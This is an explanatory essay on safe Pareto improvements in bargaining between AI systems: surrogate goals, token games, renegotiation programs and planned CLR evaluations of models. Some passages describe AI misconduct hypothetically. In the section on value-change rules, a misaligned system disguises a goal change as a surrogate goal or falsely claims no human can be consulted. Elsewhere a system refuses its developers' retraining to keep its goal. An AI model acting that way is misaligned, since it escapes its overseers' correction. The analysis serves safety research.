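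The threatener has no say in that change. Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts meant to influence an outsider. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract is meant to make the firm produce so much after the competitor enters that entry would be unprofitable. But if the firm and its workers have the same information, they will agree to cut any excessive output once the competitor has entered. The competitor foresees this, so the contract doesn't deter it. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) notes that an investment in a factory would be a firmer commitment because the firm could not easily undo it.

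The contract can bind if the firm or its workers know something the other side does not. A deal to cut output must then give the informed side no reason to misrepresent what it knows, and Dewatripont finds that sometimes no such deal exists. Private information limited what the parties could achieve in the insurance contracts discussed earlier, but here it helps them by preventing a change that would have ruined their commitment.

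Secret rewriting weakens a commitment more than open renegotiation does. The contract's costly terms benefit the firm and its workers only by influencing the competitor, so if they can replace those terms without the competitor noticing, they keep the influence and avoid the cost. A competitor who understands this will ignore the published contract. A renegotiable contract can still have some effect if the competitor can see it. *Commitment without Reputation* studies games in which one player moves first and the other has a renegotiable contract with a third party. If the contract is observable, the second player gets the best payoff available from any strategy that survives renegotiation.

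These economists do not discuss AI, so applying their work to it is an inference. The developers and their system correspond to the firm and its workers, and the threatener to the competitor. If the developers can retrain the system without its consent, they can breach the surrogate goal as well as renegotiate it. If they need its consent, a sincere surrogate goal gives the system a reason to refuse. By its own standards, the system loses 50 if it lets the threatener smash the cube and 10 if it gives in. Letting the cube be smashed would spare the developers a loss of only 10, too little to compensate the system for losing 40 more. A system that merely follows a policy of conceding, without caring about the cube, would not have this reason to refuse.

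Even a sincere goal fails if the developers can secretly replace it, and the Demand Game has the same weakness. If one country secretly restores its delegate's original objective after both countries have given up their armies, that delegate will always demand, because demanding earns its country 1 more whatever the other side does. The other country must be able to check what new objective the delegate was given and whether anyone has changed it since.

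### Promises that others can check by watching

Checking a delegate's utility function requires a clear view of how it makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies commitments that an observer can check by watching what the players do. The simplest is a promise not to take some action. In one example, a lawyer publicly promises to leave loopholes out of a contract. The other party then doesn't need to insist on a simple contract with fewer useful terms, and both parties' payoffs rise by 1 in every possible outcome.

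They also propose token games, in which players choose among meaningless labels after committing to carry out a particular real outcome for each combination. Their example is a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. Each country claims either all of it (F) or only the disputed part (P), either by announcement (A) or with its navy (N):

| | FA | FN | PA | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
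| **All, by announcement (FA)** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **All, by navy (FN)** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Disputed part, by announcement (PA)** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Disputed part, by navy (PN)** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

PA strictly dominates claiming everything, so by default each country chooses PA or PN. Suppose each expects a payoff of 5 from sending its navy while the other backs down. Their payoffs total at most 7 in any outcome, so no single agreement can give both what they expect.

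Instead, each country secretly writes "Token PA" or "Token PN" on a piece of paper. They reveal their choices together and then use a public lottery to decide which real actions to take:

| Tokens chosen | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | (PA, PA) with probability 0.2; (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) with probability 0.4 each |
| PN, PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (FN, FA) with probability 2/3; (FA, FN) with probability 1/3 |
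| PN, PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (PA, PA) or (PN, PN), with equal probability |

Each default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the original. By the same two assumptions as before, the countries should choose the tokens that match what they would have done anyway, and neither can expect to lose from the change. (A May 2025 draft by Sauerberg and Oesterheld gave −5.5 for conflict, which does not fit this rule; the published version corrects it to −4.)

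Courts or concern for reputation can help enforce these promises against breach, but renegotiation remains a problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the lottery selects a naval clash, each country faces −10 and would rather take the 2 it could get from peaceful announcements. If the countries expect to call off the clash, both choosing Token PN is worth 2 to each, instead of −4. Token PN then never gives a country less than Token PA, so both may choose it. A country that would have won 5 by default could end up with 2. The improvement is safe only if the countries would carry out a clash that both want to cancel.

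Token games also cannot help in some cases where altered objectives can. In the Demand Game, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are already efficient, so a safe improvement must leave both unchanged. But multiplying payoffs by one number and adding another leaves both 2 and 0 unchanged only if it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −5 for war. Payoffs in a token game have to be real, whereas altered objectives can make the delegates treat an outcome as bad even if it does not harm their principals.

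*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way around this that relies on outsiders. In its version of Chicken, each player dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The players replace this game with one in which they choose tokens for daring or swerving. Whatever tokens they choose, they carry out an outcome of the original game worth 6 in total. If both choose the token for daring, they also pay a total of 24 to an outside bettor, which leaves each with −9, as in the original game. The bettor buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players split the price.

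If the bettor thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36 = 2/3, so each player gains 1/3 whatever happens. The scheme works only if the bettor cannot influence play and the players don't learn the price until afterwards. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to play aggressively.

This arrangement also seems better protected against renegotiation. The bribe that Dewatripont and Maskin warned of would not work on the bettor, because waiving the payment would create no gain to share. The real outcome is already efficient, and the payment only transfers value to him.

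Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of SPI, though not the scheme with bettors, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games in which players could pay each other, or deliberately destroy some of their own payoff, produced improvements substantially more often than plain token games or altered utility functions. But altered utility functions tended to leave players less to disagree about in SPI selection, the problem of choosing among several improvements.

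### Why improve the default and not do something else?

An SPI is better for everyone than the default, but that doesn't explain why an agent would choose it over some third strategy. DiGiovanni describes this as the "justification gap" that Oesterheld identified.

With surrogate goals, one such strategy is to become more stubborn. Developers who plan to give their system the brass-cube goal could first commit it to refusing every demand. Without the surrogate, they could lose 50 each time the system refuses. Once they expect threats to target the cube, they seem to lose nothing by refusing. But a threatener who sees the commitment has no reason to threaten the cube, since the system will never give in to save it.

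Oesterheld proposes adopting the surrogate goal first and deciding on other commitments afterwards. The system then makes those decisions as an agent that would suffer from losing the cube, so it has no more reason to be stubborn than before. Even with this order, developers who know that a surrogate goal is coming may already be making other decisions differently. DiGiovanni instead suggests looking for changes that improve on any original strategy. Renegotiation programs aim to do this by keeping an agent's original strategy but accepting a matching Pareto improvement if bargaining fails.

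### Rules that forbid changes of value

A safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. They have a good reason, since a system that can rewrite its own goals might drift from what they intended, and they might not be able to correct it. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one might be in later conflicts.

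DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, and expects it to add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic if the system decides when the exception applies. A misaligned system could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, or wrongly conclude that no human is available. The exception might also apply too late, because the system may already have made the commitments that Oesterheld thinks should come after adopting a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid both problems by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance and installing it themselves, which the original rule already allows.

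## Would each AI choose to let its commitments be renegotiated?

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off if they all adopt it, but each AI must still decide whether to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies that decision for AIs that have beliefs about one another and maximise their expected payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer had instead considered principals who could not put probabilities on what their delegates would do.

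In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action, so players can make conditional commitments. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then defect.

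### How two programs can clash

Being able to read each other's code does not guarantee agreement. In the Scheduling Game, two people send AI assistants to settle the time of a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both AIs choose the same slot. Each AI prefers a different slot:

| What the AIs choose | AI 1's payoff | AI 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
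| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

AI 2 might submit a flexible program that accepts Slot 1 if AI 1's code is "always Slot 1" and otherwise insists on Slot 2. This avoids a clash with a stubborn opponent and gets Slot 2 from one that would yield. Suppose AI 1 thinks that AI 2 will submit the flexible program with probability p, and "always Slot 2" otherwise. Insisting on Slot 1 earns AI 1 an average of 3p, while "always Slot 2" earns it 1 for certain, so insisting is better if p is above 1/3. If AI 2 has the mirror-image belief, it insists on Slot 2, and both get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best choice given its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

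They assume that the AIs commit independently and at the same time. In practice, one AI may commit first in the hope that the other will give way. In his 2026 agenda for CLR, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more. He reports unpublished work in which the main argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, though he wants to check this more precisely.

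*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops the assumption and considers an AI that deliberately stops receiving news of its rival's commitments. The rival then cannot influence it by committing early. But the rival might cut itself off for the same reason, and both could end up locked into incompatible demands.

### A program that accepts a better deal

A renegotiation program combines a default program with a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. For example, the function might leave every agreement alone and turn every clash into Slot 3. This is how Algorithm 1, the basic version, works for AI 1:

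1. Line 1 checks whether AI 2 has also submitted a renegotiation program. If it hasn't, AI 1 runs its default program against AI 2's program (lines 7 and 8).
2. If it has, line 2 works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Line 3 applies each player's renegotiation function to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results match, AI 1 plays its part in the improved outcome (line 4). If they differ, it takes the action that its default would have taken against AI 2's default (lines 5 and 6).

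In the clash above, the defaults choose Slots 1 and 2, both functions return Slot 3, and each AI gets 1 instead of 0. If both defaults had chosen Slot 1, nothing would have changed.

Each AI must be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in circumstances that never arise. Otherwise AI 1 could not rule out that AI 2 was demanding more because AI 1 had offered to renegotiate. The promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study would not solve this problem, since watching a player's actions cannot show how it would have acted in other circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might solve it if developers leave all the bargaining to an AI that has one. The other side might then need to verify only the change of goal.

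Proposition 2 of the 2025 paper gives a reason for an AI to choose a renegotiation program. AI 1 can take any program it was going to submit and make it the default of a renegotiation program. If AI 2 cannot renegotiate, or its renegotiation function returns a different result from AI 1's, AI 1 acts as it would have anyway. If the functions agree, AI 1 does at least as well as before. AI 1 therefore never expects to lose by adding the function. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an AI will add the function even when it expects no gain, because it prefers to have more chances to coordinate, all else equal.

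The proof requires AI 1 to be certain that AI 2 won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. When the two programs don't renegotiate, AI 2's program must respond to AI 1's renegotiation program exactly as it would to AI 1's default program alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, because in those cases AI 1's two programs treat AI 2 identically.

However, the assumption, read literally, fails for the flexible program in their own example. That program gives way only to the exact code "always Slot 1". If AI 1 added a renegotiation function to that code, the flexible program would no longer recognise it and would choose Slot 2, leaving AI 1 with 0 instead of 3. A better-designed program could recognise that the two versions behave alike, but AI 1 would have to be sure that AI 2 had submitted such a program.

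The 2026 agenda gives another reason for doubt. An AI may avoid reacting to the details of another's program because the other might exploit those reactions. It might rely instead on a coarse sign, such as whether the other AI uses SPIs at all. An AI that refuses to use SPIs could then bargain harder against every AI that does.

### When the AIs want different improvements

Proposition 2 holds for any renegotiation function, including a selfish one. Neither AI loses anything by adding a function that turns every clash into the slot it prefers, which is Slot 1 for AI 1 and Slot 2 for AI 2. But these functions never match, so both AIs still get 0. This repeats their original disagreement and is the SPI selection problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer identified.

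DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in Algorithm 2. Each program specifies a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the default, and the set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand. The AIs have to use the same rule, but they have little reason to fight over which rule to use, because they could reach the same outcome under a different one by adjusting their sets.

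The solution relies on the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), which lists each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each AI's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs as Slot 3.

If the AIs would otherwise clash and get nothing, AI 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives AI 2 exactly 1 and AI 1 between 1 and 3. Lotteries over the slots can produce all of these outcomes. AI 2 likewise adds every outcome that gives AI 1 exactly 1 and AI 2 between 1 and 3. The two additions share only (1, 1), so the AIs can agree on at least that outcome, even if neither predicted the other's proposal.

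AI 2 would also get 1 by conceding completely and accepting Slot 1. None of AI 1's added outcomes gives AI 2 more than 1, so AI 2 cannot use them to get a better deal than full concession. A fair coin flip between Slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each AI, so if AI 1 offered that too, AI 2 would have a reason to reject Slot 1 and hold out for the coin flip.

AI 1's set must depend on AI 2's program because a fixed offer of (1, 1) could replace an outcome that is better for AI 1. Suppose the AIs would otherwise have settled on a lottery worth 2 to AI 1 and 0.7 to AI 2. If (1, 1) were available, the selection rule might result in it, and AI 1 would get 1 instead of 2. AI 1 therefore adds only outcomes worth at least 2 to itself and exactly 1 to AI 2.

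In Theorem 3, DiGiovanni and colleagues start from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. They prove that if every player extends its set in this way, they all get at least their PMM payoffs, and each new program is still a best choice given that player's beliefs. The theorem requires that the selection rule not make anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that they all like at least as much as the old result. Each player must also be certain that the others will not respond to its additions by withdrawing outcomes from their own sets. As with Proposition 2, the additions never lower a player's expected payoff but may not raise it, so the result relies on players preferring larger sets when otherwise indifferent.

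It is hard to justify certainty that nobody will withdraw outcomes, because Algorithm 2 offers its fallback too freely. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing this out. Without a fallback, AI 2 might include Slot 1 in its set because it could get 0 if it rejected Slot 1. But if AI 1 offers (1, 1) to any program of this type, AI 2 can get 1 without accepting Slot 1. AI 2 then has little to lose by withdrawing Slot 1 and holding out for something better, and if it does, AI 1 loses its chance of getting 3.

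The proposed repair is to give AI 2 the fallback only if it does not bargain harder because of the offer. Withdrawing Slot 1 would then once again put AI 2 at risk of getting 0. DiGiovanni says the change looks straightforward but that he still needs to confirm it works formally. Theorem 3 still holds for AIs with the beliefs it assumes, but the published algorithm gives AIs a reason to behave in ways that would make those beliefs false.

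### How much the guarantee is worth

The coin flip would give each AI 2, twice its PMM payoff, but the AIs may have reason not to accept it. Suppose AI 1 thinks that AI 2 will accept Slot 1 with probability q, and that they will otherwise fall back to Slot 3. Holding out for Slot 1 then gives AI 1 an average payoff of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Even if AI 1 could be certain of getting the coin flip, holding out is better whenever q is above 1/2. If both AIs are this optimistic, both hold out and each gets 1.

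More rounds of renegotiation may not help. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for any number of rounds, the players can have beliefs that leave them barely above the PMM, even if every round makes them all strictly better off. Each player expects the others to concede almost everything in the last round, so it makes only tiny concessions along the way.

The value of the guarantee also depends on how conflict compares with surrender. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes two countries disputing a territory worth 100, which they can divide in any way. If they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The worst efficient outcome for a country is to hand over the whole territory and get 0, so the guarantee spares each country a loss of 50.

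But if the war were a fair gamble for the whole territory and cost each side only 10, each country would expect 40 from fighting, more than it would get by surrendering, so the guarantee would not rule out the war. The guarantee protects best against the most destructive conflicts. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

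The guaranteed outcome is not itself renegotiation-proof in the economists' sense. Two AIs that end up at Slot 3 would both prefer the coin flip, and they can't switch to it only because the renegotiation procedure has ended. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not cite the 1989 papers by Farrell and Maskin or by Bernheim and Ray, so any comparison between the two lines of work is an interpretation. Renegotiation programs follow the renegotiation-proofness principle in that they write later changes into the original commitment, but they may stop while both sides could still gain.

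### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

The prospect of renegotiation can change behaviour beforehand, just as students may study less if they know their teacher would rather cancel the test. An AI that expects renegotiation to make a clash harmless has less reason to moderate its demands.

In the Scheduling Game without renegotiation, AI 1 does better by insisting on Slot 1 only if it thinks the probability p that AI 2 will give way is above 1/3. If both AIs will turn any clash into Slot 3, insisting earns AI 1 an average of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is more than the 1 it gets by giving way for any p above 0. Suppose AI 1 puts p at 0.2 and AI 2 in fact insists on Slot 2. Without renegotiation, AI 1 would give way and AI 2 would receive 3, but with it they clash and move to Slot 3, where AI 2 receives 1. AI 2 is therefore worse off because AI 1 expects renegotiation, even though renegotiating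 improves on the clash.

AI 2 therefore has reason to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni provisionally proposes two ways to make this condition precise. An AI satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would make if the other side did not take part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part.

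An AI might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part in renegotiation, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. Such an AI satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. When AIs commit simultaneously, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither AI can adjust its demands to the other's actual choice.

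AI 1 fits this description in the Scheduling Game. It insists on Slot 1 because it expects AI 2 to renegotiate, and would otherwise have given way. If AI 2 then refuses to renegotiate and insists on Slot 2, both get 0. An AI that satisfied foreknowledge independence would avoid this outcome, because it would bargain with those who refuse SPIs just as it would if it could not rely on an SPI. DiGiovanni notes that some researchers consider the condition important, but he finds the exact argument for requiring it unclear.

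Vojtech Kovarik, whom DiGiovanni cites on this point, objects that SPIs are usually framed unrealistically, as though nobody knew about them when choosing the AIs' bargaining policies. Developers who expect SPIs to make conflict less harmful may build more aggressive systems. This could happen even if they don't intend it. If aggressive systems win more concessions and seldom lose much in a clash, their owners will tend to keep them and replace the others. Two such systems could verify each other's code and follow their renegotiation programs faithfully, but still clash more often than systems built in a world without SPIs.

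Kovarik leaves open the possibility that SPIs sometimes work. His objection is strongest where developers repeatedly choose and replace the systems that bargain for them, and weaker in an isolated negotiation where they settled the bargaining policy before an SPI became available. Even in that case, the other side would need evidence of what the developers would have chosen without SPIs, and the system's code may not reveal this.

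### Testing what AI models would do

If early AI systems handle these issues badly, they could make commitments that prevent their successors from using SPIs. In April 2026, DiGiovanni wrote that CLR had found current models "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it may not apply to models released since.

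CLR plans more systematic evaluations. Some would test whether a model endorses an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or fails to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. Others would test whether the model can recognise an SPI from a definition and reason correctly about the other side's incentives. CLR intends to start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. It also wants to see whether giving models material about SPIs improves their behaviour.

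People from outside the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) who attended its February 2026 workshop stressed the need for such evaluations and for clearer concepts, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, a guide by DiGiovanni (2026), sets out a workflow, next steps based on his first attempts, and his rough view of what should count as a clear failure. These plans for measuring model behavior do not yet provide failure rates.

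Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult while the theory is unsettled. A model that refuses an SPI may have misunderstood the other side's incentives, or it may have noticed that the other side could exploit its offer, as Finnveden did with Algorithm 2. The agenda therefore focuses on clear mistakes and excludes refusals made for legitimate reasons. DiGiovanni expects that such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones.
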